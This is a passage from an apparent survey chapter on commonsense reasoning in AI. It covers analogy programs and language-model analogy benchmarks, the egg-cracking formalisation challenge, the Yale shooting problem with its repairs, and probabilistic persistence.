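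Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell disagree with Gentner about where the descriptions come from. The Structure-Mapping Engine receives finished descriptions, whereas Hofstadter and Mitchell's program Copycat builds its descriptions while it looks for the match. Copycat works on letter-string problems, such as what *xyz* should change to if *abc* changes to *abd*. The obvious rule, "replace the last letter with the next one", fails because nothing follows *z*. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) explains that Copycat can detect that *abc* starts the alphabet and *xyz* ends it, which activates the concept "opposite" and changes "next letter" to "previous letter". The answer becomes *wyz*.

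Hofstadter calls this *concept slippage*. The cook may have seen the cream curdle but expects the milk to turn sour. Slippage would also allow this change, whereas the Structure-Mapping Engine can only copy "curdled" across unchanged.

### Language models and scrambled alphabets

Letter strings later became the main test case in the debate over whether language models can reason by analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu, in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with 57 students on letter strings and other puzzles. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of letter-string problem, and the researchers concluded that it had developed an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

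GPT-3 may have seen similar puzzles in its training text, so Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, altered the problems without changing the reasoning they required. Some used an invented alphabet. If the order is *m, q, a, t, z*, then *mqa* changes to *mqt* for the same reason that *abc* changes to *abd*. On the simplest problems, across ordinary and altered alphabets, people were right 75% of the time and GPT-4 45%. On harder problems, people and GPT-4 both did badly.

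GPT-4 also struggled with number grids in which the solver fills in a blank. Moving the blank from its usual bottom-right corner lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 81% to 48%, while people's accuracy stayed about the same.

A third test used stories with the causal structure that Gentner's theory emphasises. In one, a mule suspects that some pears are rotten, wants to taste them to find out, and cannot reach them. The solver has to choose which of two stories about a girl and some records is analogous. In the analogous one, she suspects that the records are bad, wants to buy them to find out, and cannot afford them. In the other, she wants the records, cannot afford them, and then decides that they were probably boring anyway. GPT-4 picked the analogous story in 16 of 18 cases when it came first but in only 11 when it came second.

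Other tests from 2023 also suggested that models relied on surface cues. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), models were about as accurate as children aged 7 to 12 on problems of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", but largely because they chose words associated with C.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the invented alphabets tested counting as well as analogy. To find the letter two places after *q* in an unfamiliar order, a solver has to keep track of positions, which language models did badly. When GPT-4 could write and run small programs, it used them to look up positions and did about as well as people. This result supports their explanation for letter strings, although they tested GPT-4 with programs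 on only 120 problems. Difficulty with counting does not explain why GPT-4 depended on the order of the stories.

### Results from 2026

The best models now outperform people on the letter-string analogies that started this dispute. Models from late 2025 still did worse than people on analogies between less similar things.

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models the scrambled-alphabet test that Webb and colleagues used. Each model attempted 600 problems in which the relevant letters were next to each other in the invented alphabet and 600 in which they were two places apart.

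| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In an earlier study, people scored 51.5% on the harder version. Four of the five models scored higher, but models that did well on one kind of change did not always do well on another. When the task was to repair a sequence with one wrong letter and the letters were two places apart, Kimi-K3 was right 48% of the time and Qwen 3%.

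The high scores are good evidence that the best models no longer depend on the ordinary alphabet. They are weaker evidence of analogical reasoning in general, because the test uses only one scrambled alphabet and six kinds of change. The problems had also been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on them.

*ARCANA* tests analogies between things that look nothing alike. In each of its 200 tasks, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must supply the missing half of another pair. The rule linking the grids in each pair comes from something familiar, such as candles burning down on a cake. In one task, teal squares stand for ice, red for hot water and blue for cold water. Ice melts only where it touches hot water, and both become cold water. The total number of squares stays the same.

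Chen and colleagues gave the tasks to 80 students, at least six per task, with one attempt each. The students' answers were exactly right 58% of the time. Four models had twelve attempts at each task, and the researchers counted a task as solved if any attempt was right. GPT-5.2 solved 48%, Gemini 3 Pro 29%, Grok 4.1 Fast 19% and Claude Opus 4.5 7%.

Because the models had twelve times as many attempts, the real gap was probably larger than these figures suggest. But the models ran at their default reasoning settings. They were also all released well before GPT-6 Astra, which did very well on the related test ARC-AGI-3, so the gap may have narrowed since. Producing an exact grid takes careful drawing as well as a good analogy, and the solver has to know the case the analogy draws on. For example, only one of six students solved a task based on Kepler's law that a planet sweeps out equal areas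 in equal times.

Results on the pulley tasks suggest that finding the right comparison does matter. When the researchers asked each model what the grids represented, Gemini named a correct source for every pulley task, and it solved 67% of them. GPT-5.2 never named a correct source and solved none.

Chen and colleagues also built a system modelled on Copycat's concept slippage. Gemini suggests several things the grids might represent, then related ideas, and GPT-5.2 turns each idea into a program. The system runs the programs on the example pairs and revises those that fail. It solved 9 of 17 tasks, most of which the models had rarely or never solved on their own. The researchers had chosen mainly hard tasks, and 17 is a small sample. The method depends on having several worked examples to expose a bad analogy.

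## Why everyday knowledge is hard to write down

Allen's interval program, Reiter's defaults and the Structure-Mapping Engine all start from facts that a person has written down in the right form. Writing down the facts about one carton of milk takes a few lines, but nobody has come close to doing the same for everyday life as a whole. The 2021 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* described that goal as too distant for anyone to estimate when it would be reached.

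### Domains with few theories

In the 2017 survey of logic-based work, Davis set a modest target of roughly what a typical seven-year-old knows about the world, excluding school subjects. Researchers had nearly solved the domain of time. They had done considerable work on space, physics and people's minds but left large gaps, and they had barely started on living things, social institutions and facts about language.

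Even a large literature may not help much in writing down everyday knowledge. By 2015, researchers had published more than a thousand papers on qualitative spatial reasoning, which deals with position and contact without exact measurements. Davis and Marcus thought very little of this work applied to everyday problems. Logical theories of everyday physics were few and narrow. One shows that a plugged bathtub eventually overflows if water keeps running into it, and another that a blade that starts outside an object cannot carve a sealed cavity inside it.

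A fundamental problem in reasoning about other people's beliefs is deciding which consequences of those beliefs they notice. If a theory makes no assumption about this, Ann may know that Paris is in France and London is in England, yet not know that London is in England and Paris is in France. If it assumes that she notices every consequence, she can solve any logical puzzle instantly, which no real reasoner can do. A theory in between must let her miss something obvious at some point, because a long proof consists of small, easy steps. Davis considers none of the three options satisfactory.

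Reasoning about simple situations can also require many unstated premises. A biology textbook explains that when the water level in a lake falls, two smaller lakes may remain, each with its own population of animals. Davis needed eight premises, not counting general axioms about space and motion, to infer that fish from the two lakes can never touch. One premise is that a fish is always inside some lake. Another is that fish move continuously, since otherwise a fish could vanish from one lake and reappear in the other.

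Davis points out that even this is inadequate. It covers the fish alive when the lake divided but not their descendants, and many fish breed without touching. A fish can also leave the water, although it soon dies. Davis estimates that an adequate version would be four or five times as long.

### The cockroach and the carrot

Besides theories of whole domains, a machine needs a vast number of particular facts. Davis and Marcus describe a *long tail*, in which a few cases come up constantly and an enormous number hardly ever do. For example, the phrase "of the year" is very common in English, but a Google search in June 2015 found no instance of "moldy blueberry soda", which any reader understands at once.

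Davis and Marcus conjecture that people seldom write down everyday facts and seldom need them. One example is a robot waiter finding a cockroach in a glass, a situation that few texts mention and few waiters ever face.

If a robot's first hundred rules cover 95% of the glasses it picks up, and each further rule matters for only one glass in 100,000, the next hundred rules raise the coverage to just 95.1%. These invented numbers illustrate a pattern that Davis and Marcus often see in AI, where researchers quickly get a system to a mediocre level and then improve it more and more slowly.

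Collecting facts automatically did not solve the problem. NELL, a program that had been gathering facts from the web since 2010, had found 9,047 instances of "amphibian" by June 2015 but none of "poem". Another system, when asked what is located in wood, returned a cemetery and the *Lewis and Clark Law Review*. It did not distinguish wood the material from a wood full of trees.

A robot that could infer the fact about the cockroach from general knowledge about insects, hygiene and guests would not need to store it. General rules can therefore help with the long tail, but someone has to decide how general to make them. If you stick a pin into a carrot and pull it out, the hole is in the carrot, not the pin. A rule about pins and carrots does not cover a fork and a potato. A rule about pushing any sharp object into any other object covers the fork, nails in wood and staples in paper. But it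 is wrong about a pin in water, where the hole fills in immediately, and it leaves out a finger pushed through a knitted mitten.

Adding exceptions to the rule brings back the qualification problem, and writing a separate rule for each material brings back the long tail. Davis and Marcus knew of no general solution.

These difficulties also discourage people from writing down everyday knowledge. A few everyday facts are easy to collect but of little use, because the next problem will probably need different ones. A complete commonsense reasoner would be very valuable, especially in robotics, but its builders might see little benefit until they had finished a large part of it. Software developers prefer projects that are useful at every stage, so efforts like Cyc have been rare.

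### Cracking an egg

One way to study the difficulty is to formalise a single everyday scene thoroughly. Miller and Morgenstern's *Problem Page*, a website that collects such challenges, includes one that Davis contributed in 1997. In it, a cook cracks a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl, holds it over the bowl and pulls the two halves of the shell apart. The contents fall gently into the bowl with the yolk unbroken, and the cook still holds the shell. The task is to write down enough general knowledge for a program to derive this result.

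A simple version in the event calculus could begin with three rules:

1. Initiates(Hit(e, b, f), Cracked(e), t) ← Hard(b) ∧ min(e) ≤ f ≤ max(e)
2. Initiates(MoveOver(e, b), Over(e, b), t)
3. Initiates(PullApart(e), In(contents(e), b), t) ← HoldsAt(Cracked(e), t) ∧ HoldsAt(Over(e, b), t)

The first rule is that hitting egg e against bowl b with force f cracks the egg if the bowl is hard and the force is neither too weak nor too strong. The second is that after someone moves the egg over the bowl, the egg is over the bowl. The third is that pulling a cracked egg apart over a bowl puts its contents in the bowl.

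Suppose the cook hits the egg at time 1 with a suitable force, moves it over the bowl at time 2 and pulls it apart at time 3. The first rule makes the egg cracked from time 1, and the second puts it over the bowl from time 2. Nothing ends either fluent before time 3, so both still hold then. The third rule therefore applies, and the program derives that the contents are in the bowl.

This gives the main result, but nothing about the yolk or the halves of the shell. The website also asks for solutions that handle a wide range of variations, a property McCarthy called *elaboration tolerance*. Davis explains in *The Naive Physics Perplex* (1998) that exploring variations is the best evidence of understanding, because a programmer can prepare explanations in advance for a limited set of scenes. The three rules do badly on most of the website's variations below.

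| Variation | Result from the three rules | Knowledge to add |
|---|---|---|
| The cook hits the egg much too hard | The egg stays whole | Too strong a blow shatters the shell and may break the yolk |
| The bowl is upside down | The contents are in the bowl | A bowl holds liquid only if its opening faces up |
| The bowl is smaller than the egg | The contents are in the bowl | The sizes of both, and the fact that liquid overflows |
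| The egg is hard-boiled | The contents are in the bowl | Boiling makes the contents solid, so they do not pour out |
| The cook uses a coconut | Nothing cracks | When two things collide the weaker may break, so the bowl is at risk |

Persistence can turn a gap in the rules into an error, as when the cook hits the egg too hard. The force is above the first rule's upper limit, so that rule does not apply. No other rule makes the egg stop being whole, so the program concludes that it is still whole. Each repair also requires knowledge of a different subject, such as the shape of containers, cooking or the strength of materials.

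Three published solutions had appeared by 2004, all using logics of action. Vladimir Lifschitz presented one at a symposium in 1998. Morgenstern's *Mid-Sized Axiomatizations of Commonsense Problems* (2001) is 52 journal pages long, and Shanahan's *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning* (2004), which uses the event calculus, is 25. These lengths include discussion as well as axioms.

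All three solutions leave out a good deal. Johnston and Williams (2007), in *A Generic Framework for Approximate Simulation in Commonsense Reasoning Systems*, report that Morgenstern commented on how hard it is to describe in logic how the liquid flows from the egg into the bowl. They also found the three solutions brittle when the scene changed, though they were proposing a rival method.

Critics disagree about whether logical formalisations of cracking an egg contain too little detail or too much. Kunze, Dolha and colleagues wanted a robot to predict the effects of its own movements. In *Simulation-based Temporal Projection of Everyday Robot Object Manipulation* (2011), they argue that the result depends on exactly where and how hard the egg is hit, how firmly the robot holds it and the state of the yolk, and that logical theories tend to leave out such details. Hedblom, Kutz and Peñaloza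 (2019) consider the earlier formalisations long, complex and unlike the way people seem to think about the scene. Both criticisms may be right, since a cook can have a simple idea of what cracking an egg involves and still rely on practice to judge the force.

Johnston and Williams instead built a simulator called Slick, which represents an eggshell as about 60 particles joined by 90 links. Each link snaps if it stretches too far. The program applies simple laws such as gravity and momentum at each moment, and cracks appear without a rule about cracking. The user can simulate a clay bowl by changing a few numbers. Johnston and Williams gave no measured comparison with the logical solutions. They found that the most tedious part was adjusting the numbers until the egg cracked when dropped from a suitable height.

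A simulator also needs details that people don't need. In an example from Davis's survey, someone shakes a closed can half full of sand. Anyone can infer that the sand stays inside, but a simulator would need the starting position of every grain.

### One carton of milk in three notations

Writing down the facts is harder still when several kinds of reasoning must use them, because each works best with a different notation. The facts about the milk can be written as events and fluents, as rules with exceptions, or as a network of relations.

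**Events and fluents.** The event calculus records what happened and when:

- Happens(TakeOut(milk), 8:00)
- Initiates(TakeOut(x), OnCounter(x), t)
- Terminates(PutAway(x), OnCounter(x), t)

From these a program can work out, as before, whether the milk is still on the counter. The version of the event calculus in Davis's survey can also express delayed effects:

Trajectory(OnCounter(milk), 8:00, Spoiled(milk), 8 hours)

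This means milk put on the counter at 8:00 will be spoiled eight hours later. As written, the statement allows no exception for long-life milk. It also gives no reason for the spoilage, so a program looking for analogies could not tell that warmth was the cause.

**Rules with exceptions.** Default logic can represent the fact that milk usually spoils:

- (Milk(x) ∧ StoodOutAllDay(x) : Spoiled(x)) / Spoiled(x)
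- SealedLongLife(x) → ¬Spoiled(x)

The second rule supplies the exception, but "StoodOutAllDay" is a single label with no start or end time. The rules do not specify whether ten hours counts as all day, or whether the label still applies if the milk spent the afternoon in the refrigerator. An analogy program cannot do much with the label either, because the label does not separate the warmth from the time.

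**A network of relations.** A network can represent the same facts as labelled links:

- milk —is a→ dairy product
- cream —is a→ dairy product
- milk —stood in→ warm kitchen
- cream —stood in→ warm kitchen
- [cream stood in warm kitchen] —caused→ [cream curdled]

An analogy program can now align the milk with the cream and infer that the milk has curdled too. But the links have no dates, so the network does not show whether the milk stood out for ten minutes or ten hours. It also does not show whether standing in a warm kitchen always, usually or only once caused curdling.

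ConceptNet, a large network of everyday facts, links "person" to "restaurant" with the ambiguous label "AtLocation". Davis notes that the link could mean that every restaurant has people in it during opening hours, that many people go to a restaurant at some time, or that somebody is always in some restaurant somewhere. William Woods warned about this sort of ambiguity in 1975, and Davis found it still common in 2017. Designers can add the missing detail, but the network then loses the simplicity that made it attractive.

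| Notation | What a program can do easily | Missing for the other kinds of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Events and fluents | Work out how long the milk was out | "Usually", and the reason milk spoils |
| Rules with exceptions | Withdraw the conclusion for long-life milk | Starting and finishing times, and separate parts to align |
| Network of relations | Align the milk with the cream | Dates, and how reliable each link is |

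A program that kept all three versions would also have to keep them consistent. Suppose the cook learns that a housemate put the milk away at noon and took it out at 17:45. The program can easily update the events, but "StoodOutAllDay(milk)" and the link between the milk and the warm kitchen won't change unless something connects them to the events. A programmer could add a rule that milk has stood out all day after eight unbroken hours on the counter. But the right number of hours depends on the temperature of the kitchen, so choosing it raises the problem of the pin and the carrot again.

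Putting all everyday knowledge into one sufficiently expressive logic does not solve the problem. In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes distinguished between a notation that can express the facts someone has and one that can also express the reasoning needed to solve a problem. Delgrande and colleagues make a similar distinction, and say that researchers arguably still do not know how to fully represent and reason with the statement "birds normally fly".

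### What language models learn from text

Language models avoid much of the work of writing everyday knowledge down by hand. Nobody has to decide which domains to cover, how general each rule should be or which notation to use, because the model learns from text about all kinds of domains. Developers also do not have to finish most of the job before they see a return, because a slightly better model is usually slightly more useful.

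A leading chatbot in 2026 can explain why a waiter should not pour wine over a dead cockroach and say whether the hole is in the pin or the carrot. But these questions are now poor tests. Davis and Marcus's paper has been public since 2015 and the egg problem since 1997, so a model may have learned the answers from discussions of them.

Learning from text does not remove the long tail of rare situations. Writers leave out what every reader knows, which may explain BERT's mistake about a nine-hour speech. Newer models do much better, but rare situations are also hard to test for. A thousand randomly chosen everyday questions would mostly cover common situations and might include none about cockroaches.

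What a model has learned is also hard to check. Delgrande and colleagues point out that when knowledge is written in explicit symbols, people can correct a false statement without changing the program that reasons with it, and the program can justify a conclusion by listing the statements it used. Davis wrote in 2017 that people can rarely match an individual number in a neural network with a recognisable feature of the world. Researchers have since learned to identify some concepts inside networks, but nobody can print out everything a language model has learned about milk and check it line by line.

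Asking the model is an imperfect substitute, because its answer may depend on how the question is asked. GPT-4's answers changed when the order of two stories was reversed, and GPT-5-mini often recognised that a fact mattered but did not act on it. A correct reply to one question about spoiled milk is therefore weak evidence that the model will use the same fact when planning breakfast.

Explicit knowledge is not easy to check either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even fairly small sets of axioms can have unexpected consequences, and by 2015 nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Variations like those in the egg problem can test both kinds of system if they are new. Someone still has to invent them and decide the correct answers, which for everyday questions can only be checked against other people's common sense.

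## Joining time with default assumptions: the Yale shooting problem

When the cook assumes that the milk stayed on the counter all day, she is making a default assumption about time. Researchers had long expected nonmonotonic logic to handle such assumptions. In 1986, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University used a story of three events to show that the obvious way of combining temporal reasoning with defaults fails.

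### What an action leaves unchanged

In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove in logic that one person can reach another by looking up a telephone number and dialling it. The proof failed because their premises allowed the caller's telephone to vanish, or the other person to leave home, while the caller was reading the phone book. They had to add that looking up a number would cause neither. The *frame problem* is how to say what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact.

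The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses two rules to illustrate the problem. Painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving it gives it a new position. Suppose someone paints a red box blue in the house and then carries it into the garden. The rules do not imply that the box is still blue, because they leave open whether carrying it changed its colour. The programmer needs a *frame axiom* stating that moving an object does not change its colour, and another stating that painting it does not change its position. With M actions and N fluents, this takes almost M × N axioms. A kitchen with 100 actions and 500 fluents would need nearly 50,000, and some would be false in unusual cases, such as moving the box into a vat of paint.

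The natural remedy is to assume by default that fluents persist. McCarthy wrote this as a single axiom:

Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, e, s) → Holds(f, Result(e, s))

Here s is a situation, a stretch of time during which nothing changes, and Result(e, s) is the situation after event e. Ab(f, e, s) means that event e is abnormal with respect to fact f in situation s. The axiom states that a fact stays true after an event unless the event is abnormal with respect to it. The programmer still lists the exceptions, such as that going to sleep is abnormal with respect to being awake. Circumscription then assumes that there are as few abnormalities as the facts allow.

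### Load, wait, shoot

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this remedy on a person and a gun. Besides the persistence axiom, their theory has three rules:

1. The person is alive in the first situation, S₀.
2. After a Load event, the gun is loaded.
3. If someone shoots while the gun is loaded, the person is dead afterwards, and the shot is abnormal with respect to being alive.

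Someone loads the gun, waits and then shoots the person. No rule covers waiting, so every fact should still hold afterward, and the shot should kill the person. The logic allows this sequence of events, but it also allows another.

| Situation | Expected sequence | Unwanted sequence |
|---|---|---|
| S₀, at the start | Alive | Alive |
| S₁, after loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| S₂, after waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
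| S₃, after shooting | Dead, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| Abnormalities | One: the shot ends "alive" | One: the wait ends "loaded" |

(The gun is still loaded at the end of the expected sequence because no rule states that firing empties it.)

In the unwanted sequence, the gun becomes unloaded while nothing is happening. This breaks none of the rules, because the rule about shooting applies only to a loaded gun, and the persistence axiom lets a fact stop being true if the change counts as one abnormality.

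Every sequence has at least one abnormality. The gun is loaded in S₁. If it is still loaded in S₂, the shot is abnormal with respect to "alive". If it is no longer loaded, the wait was abnormal with respect to "loaded". Counting abnormalities gives a tie. Circumscription looks for a set of abnormalities that contains no smaller workable set, rather than counting them. The two sequences have different one-member sets, so neither set contains the other and both are minimal.

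A circumscribed theory implies only what is true in every minimal sequence. It therefore implies that the person is alive and the gun is loaded in S₁, and that the person is still alive in S₂. It implies little more about S₃ than that the person is alive or dead.

Hanks and McDermott explain the tie by whether a reasoner makes the assumptions forwards or backwards in time. A reasoner who starts at S₀ assumes that the loaded gun stays loaded during the wait, and so concludes that the shot kills. A reasoner who starts at S₃ assumes that the person survives the shot, infers that the gun was not loaded, and so has to accept that the wait unloaded it. Both apply the same default correctly, but people want the forward reasoner's conclusion.

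The result does not depend on McCarthy's logic or on the notation for time. Reiter's default logic produces two extensions that match the two sequences, and so does a third nonmonotonic logic, which McDermott had helped to invent. Hanks and McDermott also got the same result with a different notation. *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987), an expanded version of their paper, appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

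A logic that gives both answers to the Nixon diamond is working correctly, because the facts do not settle the question, but in the shooting problem everyone knows what happens. McCarthy accepted the point in a message of January 1986, preserved in SAILDART (1986), an archive of old files from Stanford's AI laboratory. He wrote that circumscription did just what it should for the Nixon diamond but not always in other cases, and that it was not yet clear whether to change the logic, the theories or both.

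### Preferring later changes

Yoav Shoham proposed choosing the sequence in which abnormalities occur as late as possible, a criterion called *chronological minimality*. It selects the expected sequence, in which nothing abnormal happens until the shot, over the unwanted one, in which something abnormal happens during the wait. Vladimir Lifschitz got a similar effect by letting the programmer specify that circumscription should minimise abnormalities at earlier moments first.

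The preference goes wrong when a reasoner has to explain a change instead of predicting one. In a story that goes back to *The Logic of Persistence* (Kautz, 1986), someone parks a car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening. A reasoner who prefers later changes concludes that a thief took it at the last possible moment. The cook would make the same mistake on finding the carton back in the refrigerator at 18:00. The cook would conclude that the carton stood out for nearly ten hours, until 17:59, and should be thrown away, although someone may have put it back at 8:05.

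Hanks and McDermott also noticed that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. But their main complaint was that the new versions of circumscription explained nothing, because someone first had to work out on other grounds that earlier persistence should take precedence, and then contrive an axiom to produce that result. They thought such axioms usually ended up as "hopefully harmless decorations" to the real theory.

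### Listing what can change each fluent

Another approach uses no default assumptions during reasoning. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (Schubert, 1990) starts from an idea of Andrew Haas's. The programmer lists what could have changed each fluent, instead of listing what each action leaves unchanged. For example, if a robot has stopped holding an object, it must have put the object down.

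Reiter turned this into a general recipe in 1991. Each fluent gets one *successor-state axiom*, which states that the fluent is true after an action exactly when the action made it true, or when it was true already and the action did not make it false. With an "unload" action added to the story, the axioms are:

Loaded(Result(a, s)) ↔ a = Load ∨ [Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ Unload]

Alive(Result(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬[a = Shoot ∧ Loaded(s)]

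The sign ↔ means "if and only if", and ∨ means "or". The answer now follows by ordinary deduction:

- After loading, the gun is loaded because the action was Load. The person is alive because the action was not Shoot.
- After waiting, the gun is still loaded, because it was loaded before and waiting is not unloading. The person is still alive.
- After shooting, the person is not alive, because the action was Shoot and the gun was loaded.

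The gun cannot become unloaded on its own, because the axiom for "loaded" allows only one way for the gun to lose that property. A theory with 500 fluents needs 500 such axioms, however many actions there are.

This approach requires the programmer to know every way in which each fluent can change. If a later version of the story includes a child who takes out the bullets, the programmer has to rewrite the axiom for "loaded", because the new fact contradicts it. The assumption that nothing else changes the gun is still a default, but the programmer now makes it when writing the axioms, and the program cannot retract it.

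Working out what stays the same also takes computation. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, calls this the *inferential* frame problem and argues that successor-state axioms solve only the problem of writing the knowledge down. To find out whether the milk is still on the counter after a thousand actions in other rooms, a program has to apply the axiom a thousand times. Thielscher's alternative keeps a description of the whole state and specifies only what each action adds to it and removes from it, so everything else carries over without further inference.

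### Settling the events first

The event calculus, whose axiom of persistence appeared earlier, needs only a few facts for this story:

- Happens(Load, 0), Happens(Wait, 1) and Happens(Shoot, 2)
- Initiates(Load, Loaded, t)
- Terminates(Shoot, Alive, t) ← HoldsAt(Loaded, t)

In the versions that use circumscription, the reasoner minimises the list of events and the list of effects separately, before applying the axiom of persistence to work out which fluents hold. It assumes that nothing happened except the three recorded events, and that they have no effects except those listed. No event on the list ends "loaded", so the gun is loaded at time 2 and the shot kills.

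In the original theory, the problem arose because a reasoner could avoid one abnormality (the death) by accepting another (the unloading). Separating the steps prevents this by making the reasoner determine what the wait does before considering whether the person survives.

But a list of events that is closed too early can conflict with later observations. If the person turns out to be alive after the shot, this contradicts the event calculus theory, whose events and effects imply a death. The reasoner then has to switch to abduction and suppose an extra event, such as someone unloading the gun. This takes more work than preferring later changes, but it gives a better answer to the stolen car story. A theft at any time between morning and evening would explain the empty space, so the time of the theft stays open.

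### Stories that break the repairs

Each repair gets the original story right. Small changes to the story show how they differ.

| Change to the story | Preferring later changes | Successor-state axioms | Event calculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person waits three times, and the victim turns out to be alive | The gun became unloaded during the last wait | Contradiction, unless the reasoner supposes another action | Contradiction, unless the reasoner supposes another event |
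| Instead of waiting, someone spins the cylinder, which may or may not leave a bullet in line | The victim certainly dies | The axioms allow only one outcome for each action | Needs an extension for effects that may or may not occur |
| The victim was walking, and only the living can walk | The victim dies and stops walking | Contradiction, because no listed action stops the walking | Contradiction, for the same reason |

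A reasoner who prefers changes to happen later concludes that the spin left the gun as it was, because any effect would be an early change. It therefore ignores the possibility that the spin did something. In the walking story, the other two repairs fail because the programmer listed "stop walking" as the only action that ends a walk. Adding a rule that whatever ends a life also ends a walk fixes both theories, but the programmer has to foresee every such side effect or find a systematic way to derive them.

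Testing one story at a time could go on forever. Erik Sandewall developed a method for proving that a logic gives the intended answers for a whole class of stories defined in advance. *PMON+* (Doherty, 1996) describes and extends a logic that passed this kind of assessment for one class. In Sandewall's repair, each action marks the fluents it may change, and every unmarked fluent must stay the same. Waiting marks nothing, so the gun stays loaded. Spinning the cylinder marks "loaded" without setting its new value, so the logic correctly leaves open whether the victim dies.

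According to the encyclopedia, the frame problem in this technical form is now "more-or-less solved". This judgement is about representing actions in logic, and it assumes that someone has already written down the actions and their effects.

### Persistence that fades

In all these repairs, a fact stays true until something ends it. Dean and Kanazawa (1989), in *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection*, thought this required too much of the reasoner. If a commuter leaves a newspaper on a train, anyone can predict that it will be gone the next time the commuter rides that train, but hardly anyone could predict who will remove it or when. A program that gives up a fact only when it can infer a particular event that ended it will keep concluding that the newspaper is still on the train.

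Hanks came to a similar view in *Temporal Reasoning About Uncertain Worlds* (1987). He criticised an earlier program of Dean's in which facts persisted forever unless contradicted, and described a database in which beliefs could weaken with time. It was intended for a robot supply truck's planner, which had to work without certainty that the fuel drums were still in the loading dock.

Dean and Kanazawa gave each fluent its own *survivor function*, the probability that it is still true a time t after it became true. The simplest is exponential decay, e^(−λt), where a larger λ means faster decay. In their example, the probability that a truck is still at a factory dock falls by 5% every 15 minutes. After an hour it is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, and after four hours it is about 44%.

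For the milk, suppose that in this household a carton on the counter has a 10% chance in any hour of being put away. These numbers are invented. The probability that the milk has stood there without a break from 8:00 to 18:00 is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

But the cook has also seen the carton on the counter at 18:00, which makes an unbroken stay more likely. Suppose that if someone did put it away, there is a 20% chance that somebody took it out again and left it there by 18:00. Bayes' rule gives:

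P(out all day | on the counter at 18:00) = 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.2) = 0.35 / 0.48 ≈ 73%

The earlier table gives a 90% chance of spoilage for milk that stood out all day and 2% for milk that did not. With those figures, the probability that this milk is bad is about 66%. Under simple persistence, it would be 90%.

If the starting time is uncertain too, Dean and Kanazawa average over the possible times:

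π(t) = ∫ f(z) e^(−λ(t−z)) dz, for z up to t

Here f(z) is the probability density for the fluent starting at time z, and π(t) is the probability that it holds at t. If the milk was equally likely to have been taken out at 8:00 or 9:00, the sum is 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.9⁹, so the probability that it stayed out continuously until 18:00 is about 37%. Exponential decay makes the calculation fast, because a program can get each new value by multiplying the last one by a constant and adding the probability that the fluent has newly started.

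The rates can come from experience. If a program has seen four cartons stay out for 1, 3, 6 and 12 hours, it estimates the probability that the next one is still out as 100% for the first hour, 75% until the third, 50% until the sixth, 25% until the twelfth and zero after that. A sudden drop in such a curve can be a sign that a new rule is needed. Dean and Kanazawa suggest that a factory foreman might find many trucks leaving at once after an announcement that the factory is about to close.

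Fading persistence gives sensible answers to several of the awkward stories. If a loaded gun has a 1% chance per day of being unloaded, it is 99% likely to be loaded the next day but less than 3% likely after a year, as Hanks and McDermott wanted. If a parked car has a 1% chance per hour of being stolen and is gone after ten hours, there is about a 10.5% chance that it was stolen in the first hour and a 9.6% chance that it was stolen in the last, so the theft is not assumed to have happened at the last minute.

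The weak point is combining a decay rate with specific causes, because the same cause can be counted twice. Suppose the 10% hourly rate for milk came from days on which a housemate often tidied the kitchen at noon. Adding a rule that gives the housemate a 50% chance of tidying at noon would cut the probability from 35% to about 17%, even though the decay rate already reflects the tidying. Dean and Kanazawa acknowledge this problem and refer to other work on how to address it. An exponential curve also assumes that the risk is the same in every hour, which is wrong for a kitchen that is empty from nine to five.

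### Why the combination failed

The problem with the Yale theory comes from combining its temporal rules with minimising abnormality. The temporal rules by themselves imply nothing false, but they leave open whether the gun is still loaded after the wait. Minimising abnormality by itself works for spoiled milk and for Nixon. Together, they allow a case in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait although nobody unloads it, so the theory fails to imply that the victim dies.

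The default step ignored the order of events, because circumscription compares sets of abnormalities without regard to when they occur. The repairs all add this order, in different ways. Shoham ranked abnormalities by date, Reiter made each situation depend only on the one before it, and the event calculus first determines what happened and then what persisted. The probabilistic version also works forwards, from the gun's state before the wait to its state at the shot. Applying temporal and default reasoning to the same facts was therefore not enough to integrate them.

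The episode gives less support to the idea that each kind of reasoning needs its own component, since Reiter's axioms solve the problem with ordinary deduction alone and Dean and Kanazawa's method solves it with probability. The episode does suggest that a way of joining two kinds of reasoning may not work for another pair. Hanks and McDermott expected other cases of default reasoning to need other criteria, and "earlier persistence first" does not help decide whether Nixon was a pacifist.

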